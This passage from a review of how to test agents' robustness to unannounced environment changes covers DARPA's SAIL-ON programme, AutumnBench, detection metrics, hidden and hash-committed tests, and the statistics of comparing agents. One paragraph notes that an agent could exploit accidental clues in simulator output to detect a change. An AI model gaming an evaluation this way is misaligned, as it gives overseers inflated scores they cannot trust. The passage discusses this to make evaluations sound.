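- *Heterogeneity* is the variety of situations, for example when different states allow different actions.

These properties can change in opposite directions. In a maze with ten paths, only one of which leads to the goal, an agent that picks a path at random succeeds 10% of the time. If boulders block eight of the wrong paths and the agent can see them, it succeeds 50% of the time. The boulders make the environment more complex by adding a new type of object, but they make the task easier. Doctor and colleagues want to combine everything into a single value but do not explain how to weight the parts. They also leave open whether tasks in more complex domains are always harder, or only harder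 on average.

They also describe a measure that uses agents directly, which Pereyda and Holder proposed in 2020. It is the complexity of the simplest agent that can reach a given score. In cart-pole, the agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn the value of each action, and their complexity was the number of layers. The agents trained at one value of gravity and had to balance the pole at another for 100 or 200 seconds. Higher scores required more layers, especially when gravity increased.

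By this measure, stronger gravity is a difficult perturbation. But reasonable changes in gravity did not lower the score of Boult and colleagues' look-ahead agent. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments may have covered different ranges of gravity, but it suggests that a difficulty rating from one family of agents may not apply to another.

This may help explain why SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance. Holder and colleagues write that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities, but they still think it is worth looking for properties that make adaptation harder for every agent. Until someone finds such properties, researchers can only estimate difficulty by running agents, and a rating is more credible if it is based on several very different agents.

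### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a protocol called WorldTest to compare agents of any design, including people. It scores only an agent's behaviour, so the agent does not have to describe its internal model in a particular format. The test works as follows:

1. The evaluator tells the agent what type of task to expect, but not the details.
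2. The agent explores an environment *M* without any reward. It can reset the environment at any time and decides for itself when to stop.
3. The evaluator draws the details *ξ* at random and uses them to build the test: *τ*(*M*, *ξ*) = (*M*′, *R*, *H*). Here *M*′ is a modified environment, *R* is the scoring rule and *H* is the number of steps.
4. The agent acts in *M*′ and receives its score.

Unlike T-SAL, WorldTest includes observations in its definition of an environment, so a researcher can specify a change to them. WorldTest also measures something slightly different from robustness, because it has no score from before the change and agents know what kind of test is coming. SAIL-ON introduced its changes without warning.

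AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 grid worlds with three tasks each, for 129 tasks in total. The agent must identify the hidden part of an image from six options, detect when a rule changes, or make part of the grid match a target arrangement. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People outperformed all five models in every environment and on every type of task.

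However, the scoring favoured people. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score was the 80th percentile of their results, whereas each model attempted each problem once. On a problem scored 0 or 1, the human score is 1 if at least five of the twenty people succeed. If each person has a 30% chance of success, this happens 76% of the time, while a model with the same chance scores 1 only 30% of the time. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because they believed low scores often reflected a lack of effort. This is a reasonable way to estimate what an engaged person can do, but the equivalent for a model would be the 80th percentile of twenty runs. The published gap between people and models therefore reflects differences in both ability and scoring.

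The interfaces differed too. People saw a coloured grid that updated three to eight times per second, whether or not they acted. Models had unlimited time but read the grid as lists of colour names. Most grids are 16×16, so each takes 256 words. Models received their full history, so 100 steps would take more than 25,000 words. The wording of the instructions also affected the models' scores, although a large gap remained with every version the researchers tried.

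This makes some of the findings on exploration hard to interpret. Warrier and colleagues report that people used resets and waits more than models did, and suggest that people used resets as experiments. But the human interface recorded a wait automatically whenever someone did nothing, while a model had to choose to wait. The evidence on resets is stronger because both people and models had to choose them. People reset at least once in every environment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43. People also tended to repeat similar actions after a reset, as someone would when checking a hypothesis.

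The rule-change task raises the same issue as the two definitions of novelty. Warrier and colleagues describe the correct answer in one place as the step at which the rule changes, and in another as the first step at which observations differ from what the original rule predicts. Suppose clicking on a red block stops working at step 10, but the agent first clicks on one at step 25. Scoring against step 10 would penalise the agent for missing a change it could not have detected before step 25. Scoring against step 25 avoids this, but the correct answer then depends on each agent's actions.

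## Can a test stay hidden from developers and still be checked by others?

SAIL-ON hid its changes from the agents' developers so that they could not prepare for them. This made its scores more meaningful but harder for anyone else to check.

### Ten agent teams and six evaluation teams

According to Holder and colleagues, an agent's designer often evaluated it too in earlier research, so the changes were not truly unanticipated. In SAIL-ON, ten teams built agents and six separate teams built the tests, with a firewall between the two groups.

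The evaluation teams wrote change generators for interactive domains (Angry Birds, cart-pole, Minecraft, Monopoly and VizDoom) and for perceptual ones, in which an agent recognises images or human activities. The programme ran three major evaluations, each requiring agents to handle new types of change and new domains.

DARPA's original call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), set out three phases over 42 months. An organisation could apply to build both agents and tests, but it had to explain how it would keep its agent from gaining an advantage from the organisation's own test generator.

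### One trial

Before a SAIL-ON trial, the agent and the baseline both learn the ordinary domain. Each then goes through a series of instances. Partway through the series, the evaluators introduce an unannounced change that lasts until the end. The agent must report when it detects a change while continuing its task. The evaluators repeat the trial many times and introduce the change at different points.

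Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, one of the agent teams, add in their *OpenMIND* slides that the agent started each trial afresh, so it could not carry over what it had learned. Only some trials contained a change.

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly evaluations as they stood soon after a public demonstration in late 2020. The evaluators varied the number of ordinary games within a narrow range that the agent teams did not know. A change to the game could also be partly random. For example, players might roll three, four or five dice instead of two, with the number drawn at random before each game. An agent then had to cope with a distribution rather than learn one new number.

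### Detection scores

SAIL-ON used three metrics for detection:

- *CDT* is the share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent reports a change after it happens and not before.
- *FP* is the share of trials with a false positive, in which the agent reports a change that has not happened yet.
- *FN-CDT* is the number of altered instances that pass before the agent reports the change. It covers only the correctly detected trials.

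An agent can get a high CDT without detecting anything. Suppose it ignores the game and raises an alarm with 2% probability in each game. In a trial of 100 games with a change at the fifth, it has a 92% chance of staying silent through the four ordinary games and an 86% chance of raising an alarm at some point in the other 96. Its CDT is therefore 79%, and its FP is only 8%. FN-CDT would reveal this, because the agent's alarm comes in about the 34th altered game on average. If the change is equally likely to come at any of the 100 games, the agent's CDT falls to 30% and its FP rises to 57%.

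When Musliner and colleagues removed a partly random detector from their agent for Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, the agent produced fewer false positives but also scored lower on correctly detected trials (CDT). They concluded that false positives had raised the agent's CDT score because the evaluation was biased towards trials with a change.

FN-CDT can also make a better detector look worse. Suppose agent A notices 50 obvious changes out of 100, each after one game. Agent B notices those 50 just as fast and the other 50 after 21 games. Agent B's average delay is 11 games, while agent A's is 1. FN-CDT is therefore informative only alongside CDT.

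For the programme's military domain, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a plan to infer from a mission's outcome whether an agent had detected a change. An agent would score 1 for destroying the target without friendly casualties and 0.5 for aborting without casualties. The researchers treated a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent had accurately detected the change, but an agent that aborted every mission would also score 0.5.

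### Published results from Monopoly

*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reports a blind test by the Monopoly evaluators. The agent detected 73.8% of the changes, each in one step, and raised no false alarms. The average delay was 5.86 steps because it included the full length of the games in which the agent missed the change, about 20 steps each. FN-CDT leaves those games out, so it would give a delay of one step on the same data.

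Peng and colleagues do not give the number of altered versions, which they call *n*. If each version counted once, there must have been at least 42, because no smaller number can produce 73.8%.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports a fuller set of results. The agent looked one move ahead and estimated the value of the resulting position. It based this estimate on quantities such as rents and dice probabilities, which it updated when it detected a change. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three baseline agents, with a three-hour limit per game. Class changes added new kinds of object or action, attribute changes altered values such as rents, and representation changes moved properties or changed their colour groups.

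| Change | Detected | Detected, best competitor | Games won | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
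| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent did not need to notice a change to play well. It detected only 32% of the hard representation changes but won 82% of its games after them, a higher rate than in ordinary Monopoly. Attribute changes were easier to detect, perhaps because the simulator gave the agent some of the values directly.

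The published results do not include false positive rates for these categories. The change could come in any of the 100 games, so a random alarm could reach a CDT of about 30%. The 32% for representation changes is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of detection.

A later Monopoly agent did much better on detection. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes an external test with more than 60 changes and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent's developers knew nothing about the changes, and the evaluators knew nothing about the agent's design. The evaluators sorted the changes into nine groups. The agent detected every change in eight groups and 80% in the ninth, with no false positives. It missed some changes because they appeared only after a particular action. One, for example, took effect only if a player owned all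 the green properties, which are expensive to collect.

The win rates are harder to interpret. The paper gives them as multiples of a baseline's 65%, and converting them back shows that the agent won between 79% and 98% of its games before the change, depending on the group. These were all games of ordinary Monopoly, so the groups should have had similar results. Instead, they differed by up to 19 percentage points, while the largest difference between the win rates before and after a change was 7. Small numbers of games or different opponents may explain this range, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

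The developers' own tests give clearer evidence that adaptation helped. With the components for handling changes, the agent won 82% to 90% of its games, depending on the type of change. Without them, it still won 68% to 76%.

### Lessons from the programme

This fits one lesson Holder and colleagues draw, that agents can cope with a change through a mix of adaptation and resilience. How well an agent coped did not depend directly on detecting changes accurately, so looking for them could take time away from the task.

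Several agent teams developed methods for describing a change after detecting it, but this did not significantly improve adaptation. Musliner and colleagues found that very general strategies could work without an explanation of the change. For example, if a new kind of fence blocked the way, their agent could try removing it and see whether its old plan worked again. They also thought that some random behaviour would get an agent past certain obstacles without it detecting any change.

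Sometimes an agent's best response to a change is to ignore it. One change in their Minecraft-like domain introduced an axe that made cutting down trees take less effort. An agent that already had an axe should use it, but making one from scratch took more effort than it could save in a game. An agent that only had the recipe should therefore ignore the axe, even though it had correctly noticed it.

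Holder and colleagues also found that interactive and perceptual domains need different tests. An agent playing a game gets feedback from its own actions and can explore on purpose, but an agent that classifies images learns about a new class only if the test provides feedback, for instance by revealing some of the correct labels.

### What hiding the test costs

The organisers, who hide the changes and the generators, write that doing so is essential for building agents that can handle the unexpected but makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify.

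Secrecy can also keep developers from understanding their own results. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent did badly on hard class changes, winning 29% of its games while the best competitor won 43%. They could not investigate why because the evaluators were still keeping the changes secret. Peng and colleagues also did not learn which changes their agent had missed. They considered this reasonable, since with that knowledge they could have specialised their detector and inflated later scores.

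Musliner and colleagues also ask "Simulation Bug or Novelty?", because a fault in a simulator can look exactly like a deliberate change. If an agent correctly notices that the simulator is misbehaving in an ordinary game, its report counts as a false positive. Outsiders could find such errors if they had the test software and the records of the games.

The Monopoly evaluators also relied partly on trusting the developers. Kejriwal and Thomas write that evaluations of this kind always need some good faith, because agents are expected not to use accidental clues in the software. For example, a new field in the simulator's output might reveal a change before it affects the game. A firewall cannot stop an agent from using such a clue, but someone who inspects the agent's code might notice that it does.

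DARPA had originally planned for more openness. In its call, it expected the evaluation teams to give the agent teams their generators for use in evaluation, and it strongly encouraged open-source licences. But it also said that developers should not be able to predict the changes easily. The Monopoly evaluators reconciled these aims by publishing an example generator and keeping the one for the evaluations secret. They occasionally released a few of the changes they had used.

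Other arrangements strike the balance differently:

| Arrangement | What developers can overfit to | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Everything public | The exact test environments | Everything, by rerunning the test |
| Public generator, secret seeds | The generator's distribution | The generator at once, and the exact draws after the seeds are released |
| Secret generator | Published examples and clues from earlier results | Only the reported scores |
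| Private set run by a third party | Feedback from repeated attempts | The third party's procedures, but not the test itself |
| Secret test with a hash, released afterwards | Anything public or leaked before the test | Whether the test changed after the commitment, and the scores if the agents are available |

### Overfitting to a public generator

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) warns that researchers can tailor a learning agent to the particular environment used to test it. It proposes scoring agents on many environments sampled from a distribution, which could be open to developers or kept secret.

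Drawing new tests from an open distribution protects against memorisation only if the distribution is large. If a generator chooses with equal probability from 300 changes, and a developer trains an agent on 1,000 random draws, the agent will already have seen about 96% of the changes in a new test. If the generator instead chose from the roughly 1.57 million domains that Dannenhauer and colleagues estimated for Data Network, the agent would have seen less than 0.1%.

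New test environments may still resemble the ones used in training. Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, lets researchers measure how well agents handle new levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on levels from the full distribution. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap, and even then they had shown only that they could generalise to levels from the same generator.

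Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that testing agents only on procedurally generated levels is not conducive to progress. When a level varies in many ways at once, researchers can't tell from a low score which kind of variation caused the failure. They can avoid this problem in a perturbation test by changing one thing at a time and reporting results for each type of change.

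A public generator with secret seeds is a good compromise for many purposes. Outsiders can inspect the space of possible changes and generate their own samples without waiting for the evaluators. But a study that claims robustness to changes nobody anticipated needs at least some changes from outside the public generator.

### Secret generators and private sets

Developers cannot train on the distribution if the generator is secret, but the generator becomes less secret with use. Kejriwal and Thomas had a library of about 45 to 50 changes. Each change they released helped the agent teams prepare and left fewer for the next evaluation.

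Scores leak information too, even if nobody sees the test. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an agent to a hidden set of 50 changes, and each version has an independent 50% chance of handling each change. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average, although all the versions are equally good. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this effect, and using a second hidden set for the final score removes it.

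A third party can run the private set so that neither the developers nor the publishers of a study control the result. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles and games, does this with its "semi-private" sets. They are only semi-private because the foundation also uses them to test commercial models that run on the companies' own servers, which means sending the tasks to those companies. A fully private test requires the agent to run on the tester's computers without an internet connection. Either way, outsiders have to trust that the third party kept the set secret and scored the results correctly.

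### Committing to a test in advance

Cryptographic hashes offer a way to keep a test secret now and let others check it later. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. The evaluators could use it as follows:

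1. They put the generator, the changes, the seeds, the introduction points, the baseline and the scoring code into one file.
2. They add a long random number, compute the hash and publish it with a date.
3. The developers submit their final agents and publish hashes of those too.
4. The evaluators run the test and publish the scores.
5. They release the file, including the random number. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file is the one from step 2.

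The random number prevents developers from guessing the seed. If the file contained only a seed with about 4.3 billion possible values, a developer computing a million hashes per second would find it in little more than an hour.

The hash shows that the evaluators did not alter the test after seeing the scores, but they could still have chosen it unfairly. For example, they might try a thousand seeds on a favoured agent and commit to the one that suits it best. To rule this out, they can derive the final seed from their secret number and a public random number drawn after step 3, such as the result of a named lottery. They could also commit to several files and later release only the most convenient one, so they need to register every commitment publicly.

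A hash does not prove that the published scores are correct either. To check them, someone has to rerun the agents on the released test, which is possible only if the developers have kept the agents and are willing to share them.

SAIL-ON could have used such commitments without weakening its firewall. Developers must not know the changes while they build the agents, but this reason for secrecy ends when the evaluators stop using the test. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page lists the programme as complete, so releasing its remaining tests could not spoil a later SAIL-ON evaluation.

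If evaluators release each test during a programme, they need new changes for the next one. Bercasio and colleagues report two to four hours of work per change, so replacing a library of 50 would take 100 to 200 hours. New seeds for the same generator take almost no effort to produce, but once evaluators release the generator, developers can train on its distribution before the next test.

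## How many generated environments does a comparison need?

A generator can produce far more environments than researchers can test, so they must divide a limited number of episodes among new perturbations, new starting states and repeated runs. The number of environments they need depends on how much scores vary at each level, how small a difference they want to detect, and whether they test both agents on the same perturbations and starting states.

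### Perturbations, starting states and runs

Suppose a researcher draws *M* perturbations, gives an agent *K* starting states in each, and runs it *R* times from each starting state. Scores range from 0 to 1. The variance of the average score is

*a*/*M* + *b*/(*MK*) + *c*/(*MKR*),

where *a* is the variance between perturbations, *b* the variance between starting states within a perturbation, and *c* the variance between runs from the same starting state. The square root of the total is the standard error. About 95% of the time, the measured average falls within two standard errors of the agent's true average over everything the generator could produce.

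Extra runs reduce only the *c* term, extra starting states reduce the *b* and *c* terms, and extra perturbations reduce all three. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 episodes when *a* = 0.04, *b* = *c* = 0.01 and *R* = 1.

| Perturbations | Starts in each | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.063 | ±0.12 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.020 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.008 | ±0.015 |

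With ten perturbations, the standard error would stay at 0.063 even with a million starts in each, because *a*/*M* alone is 0.004.

The last row is the best choice only if creating a new perturbation takes no work. If creating one takes as much work as running *C* episodes, the most efficient number of starts per perturbation is about √(*C*(*b* + *c*)/*a*). With the values above and *C* = 200, this is ten starts.

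Researchers can estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from a small pilot study, which needs at least two runs from each starting state to separate *b* from *c*. If the agent learns during the test, as in SAIL-ON, its later games depend on its earlier ones, so the whole series of games counts as one run.

Language-model agents' scores can vary widely between runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation.

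At the typical level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes an estimated nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for repeated runs on the same 500 problems. Repeating the test can establish which agent is better on those problems, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about which is better on new ones.

### Variation between training runs

The behavior of an agent that learns from experience also depends on its training run. Two agents trained with the same code can end up with different policies because they started from different random weights or were trained on the levels in a different order. If the variance between training runs is *t* and the researcher trains *T* agents, this adds *t*/*T* to the variance of the average.

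This term does not contain *M*. If training runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.05, a study that trains one agent estimates the training method's performance with a standard error of at least 0.05, however many perturbations it uses. Training five agents lowers this minimum to 0.022. A researcher who only wants to know about one finished agent can ignore the term, but the result then applies only to that agent and not to the training method.

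*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources separately in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a red ball. It trained 30 agents with a memory and 30 without, then tested each three more times on the same 64 maps. About ten pairs of training runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate.

Detecting the same difference took about a hundred pairs when the score was a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task. To pass, an agent had to, among other things, succeed on at least 75% of the maps in each of two consecutive checks of 32 maps. For an agent with a true success rate of 75%, the standard error of each check is about 8 percentage points, so it often passes or fails by luck. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in the verdicts. SAIL-ON-style studies that count how many agents "recovered" could have the same problem,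 and they would lose less information by reporting the scores themselves.

### Paired tests

Testing both agents in the same generated environments takes some care with seeds, but it lets the researcher subtract one agent's score from the other's in each environment and analyse the differences. A hard perturbation usually lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out.

If each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across perturbations and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is

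0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016.

The standard deviation is therefore 0.13. With separate draws, the variance would be 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.28. The required number of environments is proportional to the variance, so a paired test needs a fifth as many.

A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's scores. For two models with similar scores, this means a correlation of about 0.5, so pairing halves the number of environments needed.

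The next table gives the number of perturbations needed to detect a true difference 80% of the time with a 5% false-positive rate. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 for each agent.

| True difference | Separate draws (per agent) | Paired, correlation 0.5 | Paired, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 63 | 32 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 252 | 126 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 1,570 | 785 | 314 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low because the calculation uses a normal approximation. By this estimate, the SAIL-ON Monopoly evaluators' library of 45 to 50 changes would be nearly large enough to detect a 5-point difference, but only if the agents' scores were highly correlated. Pairing helps little if agents fail on different perturbations, as agents with very different designs may.

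The calculation follows a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for planning tests of language models:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (variance of the difference) / (difference to detect)².

For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the first factor is about 7.85. Miller's example contains an arithmetic error. The two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12, and their correlation is 0.5, so the difference between them has a variance of 1/12. Miller uses 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the correct number is 727. A second example also uses 1/9. It gives the smallest detectable difference as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten, but the correct values are 12.9 and 6.8. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, repeats Miller's figures as strong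 evidence.

Pairing cannot cancel the random variation between runs, so researchers often average several runs as well. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When the models answer separate sets of questions, with one answer per question, the smallest difference a typical comparison can detect is 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this minimum to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

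Averaging is the main option when the test has a fixed set of questions. With a generator, researchers can instead use the same number of runs to test new perturbations. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether coding agents still fix a bug when a program randomly rewrites the surrounding code without changing how that code behaves. For each bug, the agent runs 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. If the true success rate is 50% in both conditions, the difference for one bug has a standard error of 16 points. A 20-point drop on a single bug is therefore weak evidence, but the average difference over the study's 28 bugs from one benchmark would have a standard error of about 3 points for those bugs.

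### Confidence intervals that resample whole perturbations

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced the problem of small samples before language-model agents became common. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that studies usually trained each algorithm only 3 to 10 times. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from the results to see what a typical study might have reported. The median scores varied so much that one algorithm, DER, may be better than another, OTR, although the published scores had ranked OTR higher. A reliable median took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough.

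Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals based on a bootstrap. A computer repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate the uncertainty. Their version resamples the training runs but always keeps the same 26 games. This suits a fixed set of games, but it leaves out the luck of drawing one set of perturbations instead of another. A robustness study can include it as follows:

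1. From the *M* perturbations tested, draw *M* with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each one, keep all the episodes of both agents together.
3. Calculate the difference between the agents' average scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling individual episodes would make the interval far too narrow. With ten perturbations and 100 starts in each, it would give a standard error of √(0.06/1,000) = 0.008 for one agent's average instead of the correct 0.063. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports a smaller error of this kind in real data. With 15 tasks and five attempts at each, intervals based on whole tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals based on individual attempts. Miller found that the corresponding ratio was three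 for a reading test whose 9,622 questions came from 588 passages.

Data from Bjarnason and colleagues show why repeated attempts add so little. One of their agents solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. If every attempt at every problem had this chance of success, the agent would solve only 0.5% of problems five times in a row. It actually did so for 15.5% of them, because it solved some problems almost every time and others almost never.

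Perturbations can also form families. A generator might produce 100 changes that all alter a number in an existing rule, such as the strength of gravity or the force of a push. Resampling these 100 estimates the uncertainty about further changes of the same kind. A claim about new kinds of change requires several families, and the bootstrap has to resample whole families. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) makes the same distinction for tool-using agents and warns that repeatedly splitting a fixed pool of task families doesn't measure the uncertainty about new families.

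If training runs vary too, the bootstrap can resample both runs and perturbations. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) does this for three seeds and eight tasks. The interval, from 0.13 to 0.71, excludes zero, but the researchers do not rely on it because the sample is so small. A bootstrap can only reuse the values it has, so it tends to underestimate uncertainty when there are few of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs but reasonably accurate with ten.

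*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but suggests checking whether the data suit Student's *t* interval, which can work with fewer results. For ten perturbations, a *t* interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. It assumes that the averages for the perturbations roughly follow a bell curve, which would be wrong if an agent handled nine perturbations perfectly and failed completely on the tenth.

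### Mean and worst-case scores

A worst-case score tends to fall as a researcher tests more perturbations, because each one is another chance to find a failure, whereas the expected mean score stays the same. If an agent survives each perturbation independently with probability 0.9, it survives all of 5 with probability 0.9⁵ = 59%, but all of 20 with probability 0.9²⁰ = 12%. Two studies may therefore have tested equally robust agents even if one reports "no failures in 5 perturbations" and the other "at least one failure in 20".

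Researchers can compare such studies by calculating both results for the same number of perturbations. Bjarnason and colleagues use a suitable formula, called pass^*k*, for repeated attempts at a task. It also works for different perturbations drawn from one generator. If an agent survives 18 of 20, the chance that it survives all of 5 chosen at random from those 20 is

C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 8,568 / 15,504 = 55%,

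where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This figure is comparable with a study of five perturbations, provided both studies used the same generator.

Some statistics that work well for ordinary benchmarks hide the failures a robustness test should find. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of scores and averages the rest, because a few extreme results hardly affect it. But if an agent scores 0.9 on 80% of perturbations and zero on the other 20%, its interquartile mean is 0.9, the same as if it had scored 0.9 on all of them, while its ordinary mean is 0.72. Their performance profile, which plots the share of runs above each possible score, would show the failures.

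### Rare severe failures

Even the mean can hide a rare but serious failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason, giving the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

Their separate safety score, which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one (0.25) in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also report the frequency and severity separately, which distinguishes the two agents.

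A small sample can easily miss rare failures. If 1% of perturbations cause a severe failure, 100 random draws will contain none of them 37% of the time. It takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent draws, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so 100 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

Random testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate directly would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

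A generator with known probabilities can make the search more efficient. Suppose extreme changes in physics make up 1% of its distribution. A random sample of 1,000 perturbations would include about ten. A researcher could instead draw 500 extreme and 500 ordinary perturbations, then weight the two groups' averages by 1% and 99%. This provides much more evidence about the extreme cases and still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall mean. But it helps only if the researcher has correctly guessed where the severe failures are.

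### Choosing a notable perturbation afterwards

With enough perturbations, two equally good agents will appear to differ greatly on at least one. Suppose they are equally good at each of 100 perturbations, and each agent gets ten separately drawn starts per perturbation. With the variances used above, the difference on a single perturbation has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.02/10) = 0.063. The largest difference in a given agent's favour will be about 0.16 on average. A researcher who looked only at that perturbation could report a 16-point advantage that would probably disappear in a second test.

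Significance tests do not prevent this if the researcher runs many of them. Across 20 independent comparisons with no real difference, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold is 64%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes two remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.25%. False-discovery-rate control is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported as significant.

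A striking failure is still worth investigating, but the researcher should treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new starting states. If the claim is about a kind of perturbation, the test should also use new perturbations of that kind. The new results should exclude the episodes that suggested the hypothesis, since those were selected for being extreme.

Choosing the best result after the fact has distorted published rankings. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL, one of the Atari algorithms, had been scored by the maximum of several evaluations, while most studies used the average score at the end of training. CURL appeared to beat DER, but when they scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

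Reveron-Fonseca guarded against such choices by fixing the main comparisons in advance and keeping 64 new maps sealed until the analysis plan was final. The correction for multiple comparisons also counted a planned experiment that the study never ran. In the original comparison, the agent with a memory led by 25 percentage points. On the sealed maps, an agent of the same size without a memory came within 3.3 points of that agent when its input included the number of steps elapsed. The original lead was much too large to be noise, but most of it came from information about elapsed time.

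## How is the method applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which software turns into tool calls, clicks on a website or taps on a phone. Its environment is whatever responds to those actions. For an airline's customer-service agent, the domain includes what the cancellation tool does, and a scenario includes the customer's request and the contents of the booking database. The performance function might check whether the database ends up in the correct state.

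The agent sees only the text that a tool returns, not the database itself. Researchers can therefore change either what happens in the environment or only the interface through which the agent reads and acts on it.

| What changes | Original | Perturbed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data format | Departure at 14:00:00 | Departure at 2:00 PM | Interface |
| Parameter name | reservation_id | reservationId | Interface |
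| Screen layout | Portrait | Landscape | Interface |
| Pop-up | The app opens | An advertisement covers the app | Rules |
| Dropped action | Every tap registers | Some taps have no effect | Rules |
| Faulty tool | A search returns results | The search sometimes times out | Rules |

T-SAL can describe a pop-up as a new event, but it cannot describe a new date format or screen layout, because these change only what the agent observes.

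### Format changes that preserve meaning

Rabanser and colleagues included both kinds of change in their study of agent reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between 2024 and 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 of its airline tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors.

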